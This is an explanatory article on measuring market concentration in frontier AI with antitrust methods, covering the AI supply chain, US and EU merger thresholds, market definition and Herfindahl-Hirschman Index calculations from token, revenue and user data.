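# Measuring concentration of control over frontier AI with the tools of antitrust economics

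## The frontier AI supply chain and the idea of market power

Competition authorities try to stop companies from gaining too much power over a market or abusing it. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) do most of this work in the United States, the European Commission in the European Union, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in Britain. Over several decades, these authorities have settled on standard ways to measure how concentrated a market is, to test whether a supplier can shut out its rivals, and to decide when the owner of a facility must share it. Economists and officials now apply the same methods to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and to the businesses that supply and sell them.

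### From the application to the chip

A person who asks an AI model a question is at the end of a long supply chain. Economists call the firms near that person "downstream" and the firms that supply them "upstream".

The downstream end of the supply chain consists of applications, the products people use, and distribution, the routes by which those products reach them. Microsoft sells an assistant, Copilot, inside Word and Excel, so it reaches office workers who never looked for an AI model. Applications run on models, and the companies or divisions of larger companies that develop frontier models are called labs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one. Labs train their models on data, much of it from the open web, but they also pay for some. For example, Reddit, the discussion site, licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI.

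Training a model and then running it to answer requests, which is called inference, both take a great deal of compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Many labs rent compute from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services. The largest cloud providers, called hyperscalers, fill their data centres with chips from designers such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's most advanced chips and joins them to stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC prints its finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

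Some firms work at several of these stages at once, which economists call vertical integration. Google develops the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips, rents out cloud computing and offers Gemini through its search engine and Android phones.

Concentration differs a lot from stage to stage. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the whole chain on one index. Concentration was modest in cloud computing and the use of frontier models, then rose steeply through memory and packaging to lithography, the printing of circuits, where ASML's position gives the highest possible score. The chain extends further back to refined minerals, and one country produces almost all the world's gallium.

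Measuring the stages separately can reveal two problems that counting only the sellers of chatbots would miss. Akimitsu takes both from older economic theory. Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that when one monopolist sells to another, each adds its own mark-up, so the final buyer pays more and gets less than if the two were a single firm. Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole later generalised the concern to foreclosure, in which a firm that controls an input denies it to competitors further down the chain.

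### What a share can show

Market power is the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. A firm with market power can raise its price and keep enough customers to profit from the increase. Quality matters as much as price, since a lab could keep its subscription fee the same and give users a slower or weaker model. According to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission publishes draft revised merger guidelines*, the Commission's 2026 draft also defined market power broadly, as influence that a firm can exert, independently of market forces, over price, quality, innovation and investment.

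Economists usually express power over price as a margin: the price minus the cost of supplying one more unit, divided by the price. If authorities could observe that margin, they would have less use for market shares. But company accounts seldom record the cost of one more unit. Estimates based on accounts rest on strong assumptions, a caution that Akimitsu credits to the economist Chad Syverson. Margins are also harder to interpret in AI, because a lab spends heavily on training before it sells anything and has to charge more than the cost of inference to recover that spending. A company could therefore earn a wide margin on each answer and still lose money.

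So authorities begin with shares. William Landes and Richard Posner worked out the link between share and power in 1981, for a large firm among many small rivals that take the market price as given. The margin that maximises the large firm's profit is

margin = s / (e + (1 − s) × r)

Here s is the firm's share as a fraction, e is the percentage by which buyers cut their total purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and r is the percentage by which the small rivals expand their output in response to the same rise.

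The share is the numerator, and increasing it also shrinks the rivals' term in the denominator, so a bigger share means a bigger margin if nothing else changes. That is why a high share counts as evidence of market power. It is not proof, because the margin also depends on how easily rivals can expand. If e is 1.5, a firm with 80 percent of the market has a margin of 47 percent when its rivals are slow to expand (r = 1), but only 23 percent when they can expand quickly (r = 10). A firm with 40 percent of the market has a margin of 22 percent, nearly as high as in the second case, when its rivals can hardly expand at all (r = 0.5).

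In AI, r depends on factors such as whether a competing lab can get more chips this year, which a table of market shares does not show.

How a firm gained its share also matters. Carl Shapiro, whose argument Akimitsu summarises, points out that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, as they should under competition. Steven Berry and colleagues go further and warn against inferring market power from concentration without studying the particular industry. The Commission's draft still used market shares, but only as "useful first indicators", in a phrase quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May, for officials to weigh alongside profit margins, customers' sensitivity to price and barriers to competition.

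### The index and its relatives

Market shares are calculated within a relevant market, the set of products and places between which buyers can readily switch. The calculation is simple once an authority has defined that market, but a different definition can reverse the result.

The simplest summary is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest few firms, often the largest four. Its weakness is that it ignores how those firms divide their total. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) corrects for this by squaring each firm's share, in percent, and adding up the squares:

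HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index runs from near 0, for a market of very many tiny sellers, to 10,000 (100²), for a single seller. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives a more intuitive measure, the effective number of firms, which is how many equal-sized firms would produce the same index.

Take a market with four firms whose shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the HHI is 3,000 and the effective number of firms is 3.3. Compare it with two other markets of four:

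| Shares (percent) | Four-firm ratio | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 7,300 | 1.4 |

The concentration ratio is the same in all three. Squaring also has a practical advantage. A firm with 1 percent of the market adds only one point, so overlooking a few minor sellers barely changes the result, although a mistake about the leader's share changes it a great deal.

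One reason to square the shares, rather than raise them to some other power, comes from a model by the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and takes its rivals' output as fixed. That assumption sets r to zero in the formula above, so each firm's margin is s / e. The average margin, weighted by share, is then the sum of the squared shares divided by e. With an HHI of 3,000 (0.30 when shares are fractions) and e at 1.5, the average margin is 20 percent. The index therefore tracks market power exactly in this model. The model is a plausible first approximation for companies that must decide years ahead how many data centres to build, but a poor one for labs that change their prices and release better models every few months.

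Authorities care most about how a merger would change the index. If firms with shares a and b merge, (a + b)² replaces a² + b² in the sum, so the index rises by 2ab. When the two smallest firms in the example merge, the HHI rises by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, from 3,000 to 3,400. The increase can be calculated from the merging firms' shares alone, though the level also depends on the other firms' shares.

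### Where the authorities draw the line

The American thresholds come from the Merger Guidelines that the Department of Justice and the FTC issued on 18 December 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2023). The agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If a merger leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100, they presume that it may substantially lessen competition, and the companies must rebut the presumption with evidence. The same presumption applies if the merged firm would have more than 30 percent of the market and the index would rise by more than 100.

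An HHI of 1,800 corresponds to about five and a half equal firms, so a market of equal firms is highly concentrated if it has five or fewer. A merger between two firms with only 7.1 percent of the market each is enough to raise the HHI by 100. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set these thresholds at 2,500 and 200.

The 2023 guidelines were a project of the Biden administration, and its successor kept them, although many people had expected it to drop them. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports that the heads of both agencies confirmed on 18 February 2025 that the guidelines would stay in effect. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that Michael Franchak, an FTC lawyer, said in January 2026 that they were helping the agency with AI mergers in particular. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a lawyers' handbook that covers events up to March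 of that year, still describes them as current, and they appear to remain in effect in late 2026. Their binding force is less clear, because they state how the agencies intend to proceed and judges can disagree. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) concluded that it was too early to tell whether they would change how courts analyse mergers.

The European Commission announced new Merger Guidelines on 7 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). They apply to mergers that companies notify from 1 January 2027, and they replace the 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors and the 2008 guidelines on other mergers, such as those between a supplier and its customer. The legal test is still whether a deal would significantly impede effective competition, Business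 Quarter's *Europe overhauls its corporate merger guidelines* (2026) notes.

The Commission proposed numerical thresholds in the draft that it published on 30 April 2026. Under that draft, as set out in Crowell & Moring's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*, a merger between competitors is unlikely to raise concerns if any one of these holds:

- the merged firm's share is below 25 percent;
- its share is below 50 percent and the HHI rises by less than 150;
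- the HHI after the merger is below 1,000;
- the HHI after the merger is between 1,000 and 2,000 and the rise is less than 250.

These are the draft's figures, and the adopted ones may differ. McDermott's *Navigating the new EU Merger Guidelines*, written between the two versions, predicted further refinements. It also noted that the draft removed the 30 percent share threshold for mergers between companies that do not compete directly. This matters for AI because many of the ties are between cloud providers and labs rather than between direct competitors.

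The American thresholds identify mergers that the agencies presume to be harmful, while the European draft identifies mergers that are unlikely to cause concern. Both are only starting points for an inquiry, and the same merger can meet both. Suppose four firms have market shares of 60, 18, 12 and 10 percent, and the two smallest merge. The HHI rises by 240 to 4,408, so the American agencies would presume harm. The merged firm would have a 22 percent share, so under the European draft the deal would be unlikely to cause concern. Each view has some merit, because the merger reduces the number of firms from four to three but gives the leader a stronger challenger.

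### Three occasions for measuring

What a competition authority measures depends on its purpose. In merger review, it forecasts how the deal would change competition. The HHI suits this task because it can be compared before and after a merger. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission approved more than 99 percent of the merger cases it reviewed over the past ten years, and 95 percent without conditions.

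A case against a dominant firm concerns its conduct rather than a deal. Dominance is the legal term, used mainly in Europe, for market power strong enough to bring special duties. The firm's own market share matters more here than the concentration index for the whole market, and EU courts have long presumed dominance at a lasting share of 50 percent or more. Dominance is lawful in itself, so the authority must also show abuse. The Brussels Times' *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition* (2026) gives examples of abuse from guidelines the Commission adopted in September 2026, including predatory pricing, exclusive dealing and refusal to supply. The American ban on monopolisation is a rough counterpart.

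In a market study, a competition authority picks a sector, gathers information and publishes what it finds without accusing any firm of wrongdoing, though the findings sometimes lay the groundwork for later cases. Much of what officials have learned about AI comes from these studies. The CMA reviewed foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications, in 2023. The FTC reported in 2025 on partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. Akimitsu objects that the CMA's review treated compute only as a barrier to entering the market for models, when the more concentrated markets were upstream. The objection is a fair warning that an authority's choice of what to study can determine where it finds concentration.

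Digital markets make the measures harder to apply on all three occasions. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, observe that many digital services are free to users, that serving one more user often costs almost nothing, and that products change every few months, so this year's share may be a poor guide to next year's. The point about speed applies very well to AI, but the point about cost applies badly because every answer uses chip time.

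### Control beyond price

All of these tools were developed around the harm of buyers paying too much or getting too little for their money, but control over AI can take other forms. Akimitsu notes that a rise in the price of an upstream input barely changes the cost of the final product when the input is a small part of that cost. Suppose a material makes up 1 percent of the cost of a chip. Doubling its price makes the chip cost only 1 percent more to make, but if the supplier stops selling it and no substitute exists, the chip can't be made at all. The supplier's real power over its customers is therefore its ability to refuse to sell, and antitrust law can do little about that when the supplier is a foreign state or answers to one.

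Albert Hirschman introduced the HHI in 1945, in a book about how large states make smaller trading partners dependent on them and then exploit that dependence for political ends. Antitrust officials later adopted the index out of concern about prices. Control over frontier AI raises a concern closer to Hirschman's, because whoever has it may be able to decide who can train or use the most capable models, on what terms and for what purposes, even if no one is overcharged. The question is how much of that control the tools of antitrust can track.

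## Deciding which products belong in one market

OpenAI could have a large share of chatbot subscriptions and a small share of the models that software developers pay for, or the reverse. Antitrust authorities decide whether the two belong in one market by asking what buyers would switch to if the terms got worse.

### The hypothetical monopolist test

The usual method is the hypothetical monopolist test. The US Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, a chapter of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, and the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) describe much the same steps:

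1. Start with a narrow group of products that includes those of the firm under examination, for example one lab's models.
2. Imagine that a single profit-seeking company were the only seller of that group, now and in future, while the terms of every other product stayed the same.
3. Ask whether the company would gain from a small but lasting price rise on at least one product in the group. The American agencies often use 5 percent, and the Commission normally uses 5 to 10 percent.
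4. If too many buyers would leave for the rise to pay, add the closest substitute to the group and ask again.
5. Once the rise would pay, the group is a relevant market.

A wider group of products can also be a market. The American antitrust agencies accept narrow markets inside broad ones, and they can challenge a merger that threatens competition in any of them.

Whether the rise pays is a matter of arithmetic. Let X be the price rise and M the margin before it, both as fractions of the old price. The monopolist used to earn M on each sale. If it loses a fraction L of its sales, it earns M + X on the rest, so it breaks even when (1 − L)(M + X) = M. Solving for L gives the critical loss:

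critical loss = X / (X + M)

At a 60 percent margin, a hypothetical monopolist would profit from a 5 percent price rise if it lost less than 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or 7.7 percent, of its sales. At a 20 percent margin, it could lose up to 20 percent.

The analyst then has to predict the actual loss using the price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. At a 60 percent margin, the group passes if its elasticity is below about 1.5. High margins make the critical loss small, but the Department of Justice notes that they also normally mean customers are not very sensitive to price, so the predicted loss should be small as well. A small critical loss is therefore not enough to show that the market is wide.

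A 5 percent price rise is hard to use as a test for AI markets because AI prices fall so quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many labs' models. They found that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71 percent a year. At that rate it falls 5 percent about every two weeks, so a monopolist could impose the rise by releasing each new model about two weeks later than competition would have forced it to, without raising any listed price. The American guidelines allow for this, since the agencies may compare the monopolist's terms with those they expect in future instead of today's.

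### Free products and prices that are already too high

Many people use chatbots for free, so a test based on a 5 percent price rise doesn't work for them. Authorities can instead ask whether users would switch after a small but significant and lasting fall in quality. In the Google Android case, the European Commission asked whether phone makers, users and app developers would leave Android's app stores if the stores got slightly worse. The EU's General Court accepted this as evidence in 2022 and did not require a precise measure of the decline. The Commission uses the test to organise evidence about switching, and does not usually calculate whether the decline would be profitable.

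In *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, Hovenkamp (2026) sees promise in some attempts to use quality instead of price. Chatbots suit these attempts fairly well, because a lab can cut the daily message limit, slow the answers or put a smaller model behind the same name, and then count how many users leave. But it is hard to say which of these changes is equivalent to a 5 percent price rise.

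The test can make the market too wide when the price is already monopolised. Suppose a lab without effective rivals charges $5 for output that costs $2 to serve, a 60 percent margin, and no other price would earn it more. The elasticity of demand at that price must be 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. A further 5 percent rise would lose about 8.3 percent of sales, more than the 7.7 percent at which the rise breaks even, so the lab's models fail the test for a separate market. The analyst then widens the market to include products that customers consider only because the lab charges so much, which lowers the lab's measured share.

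If a firm with market power has already raised its price, testing whether customers would switch after a further increase can make the market look too broad. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 US Supreme Court case about cellophane and other wrapping materials. It matters little for most mergers, where the authority asks whether terms would get worse than they are now. In a dominance case, the authority should start from the price that competition would produce, but nobody knows that price for a frontier model. The price of an equally capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) is probably too low a benchmark, because most companies that host such models never paid to train them.

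### Which elasticity?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, provides an obvious candidate for the elasticity. For open-weight models that several companies host, it measures how a host's daily tokens responded when its price changed relative to the prices of other hosts of the same model. The estimated elasticity was 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

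That figure is for one host of one open-weight model, whose customers can get identical weights elsewhere. It can't be used in the test for a market of AI models, because the hypothetical monopolist would own all the hosts and keep every customer who moved from one to another. Demirer and colleagues say that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller. They also warn that OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some requests, partly by price, so customers may be less sensitive to price than they appear.

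With an elasticity of 1.11, a 5 percent price rise would lose a host about 5.5 percent of its sales. That is below the critical loss at a 60 percent margin, so a single host would count as a market by itself even with twenty others serving the same model. The most likely explanation for this strange result is that the estimate is based on day-to-day price changes, and many customers take longer to switch. The estimate also does not cover closed models, which customers can reach only through the lab or its partners, because their prices hardly differ between sellers.

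Zhang and colleagues come closer to what the test needs, estimating an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical version of a model, open or closed. But a seller facing that elasticity could take in more money while serving fewer requests by raising its price, so it should have done so already. Zhang and colleagues caution that the estimate mostly compares expensive versions with cheap ones, and that it is too low if the expensive ones have advantages that benchmarks miss. An authority would need better evidence, perhaps from a survey or a lab's own pricing experiments.

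Firms' use of several models is also evidence about switching. Hovenkamp argues that low switching costs and the use of several services let market shares move abruptly. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of business customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to about 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90 percent of their usage to a single model, which suggests they were trying out the others. This evidence is less useful for drawing boundaries between labs, because the only widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so a firm using two models may have been using two from the same lab.

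### Downloads, hosted inference and open models

*Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) treats the choice between a model download and an inference service as the first question of market definition. A download is often free, but a company that downloads the weights still needs chips and staff to run them. Running a private copy is therefore a realistic substitute for the service mainly when a buyer has enough steady work to keep the chips busy.

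Even if downloads and inference belong in one market, they are hard to add together, because a downloaded copy may serve a million people or none. Thomas examines turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic, and finds it difficult to get data that cover the whole market in comparable units. Without such data, Thomas argues, defining the market, measuring shares and assessing power "collapse into one unitary analysis of competition". An authority would ask directly whether the option of running a model privately holds down the price of inference, and would probably need surveys to find out. That approach seems right given the data, but without shares the American agencies can't use their presumption against mergers in concentrated markets.

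Open and closed models look like close substitutes on benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60 percent of the price. Buyers have been slower to treat the two as substitutes. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers Nagle and Yue calculated that OpenRouter's users could cut their costs by more than 70 percent by switching to better-scoring open models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were almost 90 percent cheaper than closed ones of equal measured intelligence, but accounted for only about 25 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025.

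If customers ignore a price gap that large, another 5 percent increase might not make them switch, which suggests that closed models are a market of their own. But the test depends on the customers closest to leaving, who may behave differently from the average customer. Open models' share of use has also grown. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put it at 69 percent of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models in one week of 2026. Some of that growth may be new work that closed models never did, and because open models' tokens are cheap, their share of spending is probably much lower.

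Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15*, an industry analyst's newsletter, that open models can set the price without winning market share. If so, they belong in the same market as closed models even when few people buy them. List prices offer little support for this argument, since Zhang and colleagues find that labs rarely change the price of a closed model after launch. But the threat of customers switching to open models could still hold down the launch price.

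Which products belong in one market may also depend on whose product the authority starts with. In one Austrian merger, the Commission started from mobile data and found fixed internet a limited substitute. In another, it started from home internet and counted both fixed and mobile. A buyer who uses an open model for translation can easily move to a closed one, while a programmer who relies on the best closed model may have no open alternative. So an authority could include closed models in the market when two hosts of open models merge, but exclude open models when two closed labs merge.

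### The frontier, coding tools and chat

How well a model from a few months ago competes with the newest one depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation advantage in capability multiplies a model's share of programming use by about twenty, but its share of trivia questions by less than two. Demirer and colleagues found that even at the end of 2025, most use was of models well short of the frontier.

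Prices give some support for treating frontier models as a separate market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a 2026 study of token prices, found that the price of economy models halved in about 1.1 years and that of mid-tier models in about 1.6, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. American antitrust agencies treat distinct prices as a sign of a distinct market. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because each flagship is a better product than the last.

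Programmers who need the best model could be a separate market if sellers can single them out. The Department of Justice looks for two conditions: sellers can offer the group different terms, and its members can't avoid those terms by buying through someone else. An ordinary price per token fails the first condition because every developer pays the same. A separate coding subscription could meet both. But if the price of a coding tool rose 5 percent, programmers might connect a general model to another editor instead, in which case the general model belongs in the market too.

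Some substitutes for AI products may not be AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that there is no single AI market and that some AI products compete with older ones. For instance, a chatbot that answers factual questions may compete with a search engine.

Chat subscriptions and developer access often run on the same models, but buyers can't readily swap them. A software company can't build its product on an employee's chat subscription, and few subscribers would write their own program to save 5 percent. Under the American guidelines, the two belong in separate markets, because market definition considers only buyers' choices. The Commission can put products in one market if most suppliers could switch between them quickly and at little extra cost. Labs that already sell both could do so, but others would struggle. Patience notes that Meta, which released its first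 frontier model in October 2026, has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell it through.

### World, region or country

The geographic market depends on whether buyers in different places face similar conditions of competition. Regulation or language can make those conditions differ, even though a lab can serve a customer on another continent as easily as one nearby. The Commission warns against inferring a world market from the reach of the sellers. Demirer and colleagues note that some cloud platforms charge different prices in different regions for the same model.

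The American agencies can define a market around customers in one place if sellers can target those customers with worse terms and the customers can't avoid them by buying elsewhere. A foreign lab's sales to those customers still count. A European market defined this way would include the American and Chinese models that Europeans buy, but exclude a lab that doesn't sell in Europe, however large it is at home.

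### A boundary that moves with each release

Defining a frontier market requires a rule for which models are at the frontier, and that rule alone can change measured concentration. Suppose the market includes every model within five points of the best score. Labs A, B and C have constant sales of 50, 30 and 20, and each lab's customers move to its newest model immediately.

| Event | Labs in the market | A's share (percent) | HHI |
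|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 70, B 67 and C 66 | A, B, C | 50 | 3,800 |
| A releases a model that scores 74 | A | 100 | 10,000 |
| B releases one that scores 73 | A, B | 62.5 | 5,313 |
| C releases one that scores 72 | A, B, C | 50 | 3,800 |

The index almost triples and then returns to where it began, although no customer has switched suppliers. The jump to 10,000 would reflect a real loss of competition only if A could now raise its price by 5 percent without losing too many customers to the older models of B and C. Plotting these figures as one series would mix changes in competition with changes in the market definition.

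Estimates from real data also depend on which models are grouped together. Zhang and colleagues count a model as frontier if it ranks in the top tenth of models available when it enters. They find that the typical frontier model's revenue on OpenRouter falls 8 percent after a year. When they compare each model only with those released in the same week, the fall is 39 percent.

In a single case, the Commission can leave the market definition open if its conclusion would be the same under every plausible definition, but measuring concentration over several years requires one consistent rule. A fixed minimum capability score works poorly because cheap models eventually pass it and fill the market with products that frontier buyers no longer want. A better rule is to include every model at least as capable as the best one available six months earlier, so that a new release does not immediately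 push out rivals. The length of the lag can determine whether open models are included. Mozilla puts the best open models about four months behind the closed ones, so a six-month lag would include them but a three-month lag would not.

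## Computing a concentration index for AI models

After an authority has defined a market, it must choose how to measure each seller's share, such as by volume or revenue. In a market with two sellers, where A sells 20 units at $10 each and B sells 80 units at $1 each, B leads by volume with 80 percent, and the HHI is 20² + 80², or 6,800. A leads by revenue, with $200 of the $280 total, and the HHI is 5,918. Revenue is usually the better measure when products differ in quality, since one of A's units may replace several of B's, while volume is better when buyers treat the units as interchangeable.

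Prices for AI models differ by even more than this. Vercel, a company that passes developers' requests on to many labs' models, publishes monthly figures on that traffic. According to its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), a token from DeepSeek's cheapest model cost a sixteenth of the platform's average in July 2026. The average Anthropic token cost more than twice the platform's average, or about 35 times as much as a token from that DeepSeek model.

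Thomas examines four units (turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic), and Akimitsu reports an index based on a fifth, the number of models each lab releases.

### Tokens

Tokens measure how much text a model reads and writes. Labs rarely publish comparable totals, so most token shares come from routing platforms such as OpenRouter and Vercel's, which can count the traffic they route to each lab.

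Akimitsu used OpenRouter's figures for 20 July 2026. About a dozen companies had a noticeable share. The largest had 19 percent, and no other reached 16 percent. The HHI was 1,149, which is equivalent to 8.7 firms of equal size and well below the American threshold of 1,800.

Token counts are hard to compare across models because labs divide text into tokens in different ways and some models use far more tokens per request. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, according to Vercel. Moonshot built K3 for long tasks, so many of those requests probably involved more work. But a model also gains share if it needs more tokens to reach the same answer. Counting tokens also favours cheap models that developers use for bulk work.

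### Why a routing platform is not a sample of the market

Routing platforms carry a small part of the world's AI traffic. In October 2025, the venture capital firm a16z put OpenRouter's traffic at over 1 trillion tokens a day, when OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) handled about 8.6 trillion. A year later, Google's API was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Even if OpenRouter's traffic had grown tenfold by then, it would have been less than a quarter of Google's. Vercel routes tens of trillions of tokens a month, which Google's API handles in a day or two.

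A small sample would be good enough if it were random, but these platforms attract developers who want to compare models and switch between them. Vercel points out that its customers can switch by changing one line of code. A bank that contracts directly with a lab does not appear in the data, nor does a ChatGPT subscriber. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of how people use open models, also found that OpenRouter's figures are skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere.

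Token shares also differ between platforms. In July 2026, Chinese developers had about 66 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, while the four Chinese labs that Vercel counts as open-weight had 36 percent on its platform. This 30-point gap is too large for both platforms to be representative samples of the same market.

Akimitsu calls the OpenRouter figure a proxy, a snapshot of a single platform rather than a census. The figure is reasonable evidence that developers who can switch easily spread their use across many labs, but it provides little evidence about customers who can't switch easily.

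### Sellers that a source lumps together

Many sources name the largest sellers and combine the rest as "others". Squaring that combined share treats the others as one firm, which gives an upper bound on the HHI. Leaving it out of the sum treats the others as all tiny, which gives a lower bound. The others must still be counted in the total used to calculate the named firms' shares. Akimitsu leaves the others out of the sum, so the HHI of 1,149 for OpenRouter is a lower bound.

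If the source ranks its sellers, the upper bound on the index can be tighter, because no unnamed seller can be larger than the smallest named one. In Vercel's data for July 2026, Anthropic had 29.8 percent of tokens, DeepSeek about 25 percent, OpenAI 12.8 percent and Google, which ranked fourth, 10.7 percent. All other sellers together had 21.7 percent.

- Lower bound: the squares of the four named shares add up to 1,791.
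- Loose upper bound: treating everyone else as one firm adds 21.7², or 471, for a total of 2,262. This can't be right, since that firm would have ranked third.
- Tighter upper bound: the most concentrated split that keeps Google fourth is two labs with 10.7 percent each and one with 0.3. That adds 229, for a total of 2,020.

The American threshold of 1,800 falls inside this range, so Vercel's published figures can't settle whether its token traffic counts as highly concentrated.

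The same method works for spending. Anthropic took 65.1 percent of spending, and the four largest frontier labs took 89 percent, which leaves 23.9 percent for the other three and 11 percent for everyone else. The HHI is lowest, at about 4,430, if those three labs had equal shares and every firm outside the four had a tiny share. It is highest, at about 4,930, if one of the three had all 23.9 percent and a single firm had the remaining 11 percent.

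On one platform in one month, the index at least doubles when it is measured in dollars instead of tokens. DeepSeek had a quarter of the tokens but only around 1 percent of the spending. But Vercel values every request at the lab's list price, so the spending shares would be different if some labs give large customers bigger discounts than others do.

### Revenue

Labs' revenue includes the direct contracts and subscriptions that routing platforms miss. It leaves out free use and a company's use of its own models inside other products, such as Gemini in Google's search engine. Some figures come from company filings and others from leaks to reporters.

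In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If the market includes only these two labs, Anthropic's revenue share is 63 percent and the HHI is 5,336.

But the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. Raising OpenAI's quarterly revenue by the same proportion, to $14 billion, removes more than half of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's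 share falls to 55 percent and the HHI to 5,047.

An index for two firms can never fall below 5,000, so the calculation must include the other sellers. Their revenue from models is hard to find. Google Cloud had revenue of $30.71 billion in the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), but that includes renting out ordinary computing and storage. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, reported $7.56 billion for its AI business, but EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) shows that this covered cloud services, the coding tool Cursor and $538 million of advertising as well as Grok.

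Adding whole business segments to the labs' revenue would also count some money twice. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes part of SpaceX's growth to computing leases and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic pays SpaceX for the chips that serve a customer, the customer's money is counted in both companies' revenue. A table that ignored these problems would show Google as the largest seller of AI models, with a 44 percent share, and the HHI would be 3,095.

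It is safer to leave the other sellers' revenue unknown and see how much it affects the HHI. The table uses revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $14 billion for OpenAI. It shows the lowest HHI, which occurs if the other sellers are all tiny, and the highest, which occurs if they are one firm.

| Other sellers' revenue from models | Anthropic's share (percent) | OpenAI's share (percent) | Lowest HHI | Highest HHI |
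|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 45 | 5,047 | 5,047 |
| $10 billion | 41 | 34 | 2,885 | 3,480 |
| $20 billion | 33 | 27 | 1,865 | 3,403 |
| $30 billion | 28 | 23 | 1,303 | 3,722 |

The HHI could fall below 1,800 only if the other sellers earned more than about $21 billion in revenue from models in the quarter, which is more than two-thirds of Google Cloud's entire revenue. No single rival could have too much of that revenue, because a large rival would raise the index again. Measured by revenue, the sale of AI models worldwide is therefore probably highly concentrated by the American standard, although an index based on OpenRouter's tokens is only 1,149.

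This total combines chat subscriptions, coding tools and developer access, which an authority might well treat as separate markets. Neither lab's total is enough to calculate an index for each market.

The index also doesn't show which lab is ahead. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, tracked the annualised revenue of the same two labs. Anthropic had $9 billion of their combined $30 billion at the end of 2025, or 30 percent. By August 2026 it had $65 billion of $105 billion, or 62 percent. Anthropic had overtaken the other lab, but the two-firm HHI only fell from 5,800 to about 5,300.

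### Users and visits

Companies announce user totals when the numbers are good, and web analytics firms estimate website visits. Rijo reports that the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, 350 million more than a year earlier.

A count of monthly users gives equal weight to someone who asks one question and someone who asks a thousand. User totals for an app leave out businesses that reach the same model through an API, and counts of website visits also leave out people who use a phone app. These measures favour companies with a free product and an easy way to distribute it, as Google has with Android. A lab that sells mostly to software developers could earn billions of dollars and still have a very small share by these measures.

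One person can use several chatbots, so the percentages of people who use each one can add up to more than 100. They have to be rescaled to total 100 before they are squared. If A and B are the only chatbots and 60 percent of people use each, squaring and adding the raw figures gives 7,200, but the two are the same size, so the HHI should be 5,000. Counting messages or time spent avoids the problem, but outsiders can rarely get those data.

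### Downloads

Download counts cover only open-weight models, so ChatGPT and Claude have a share of zero. Most of the data come from Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models.

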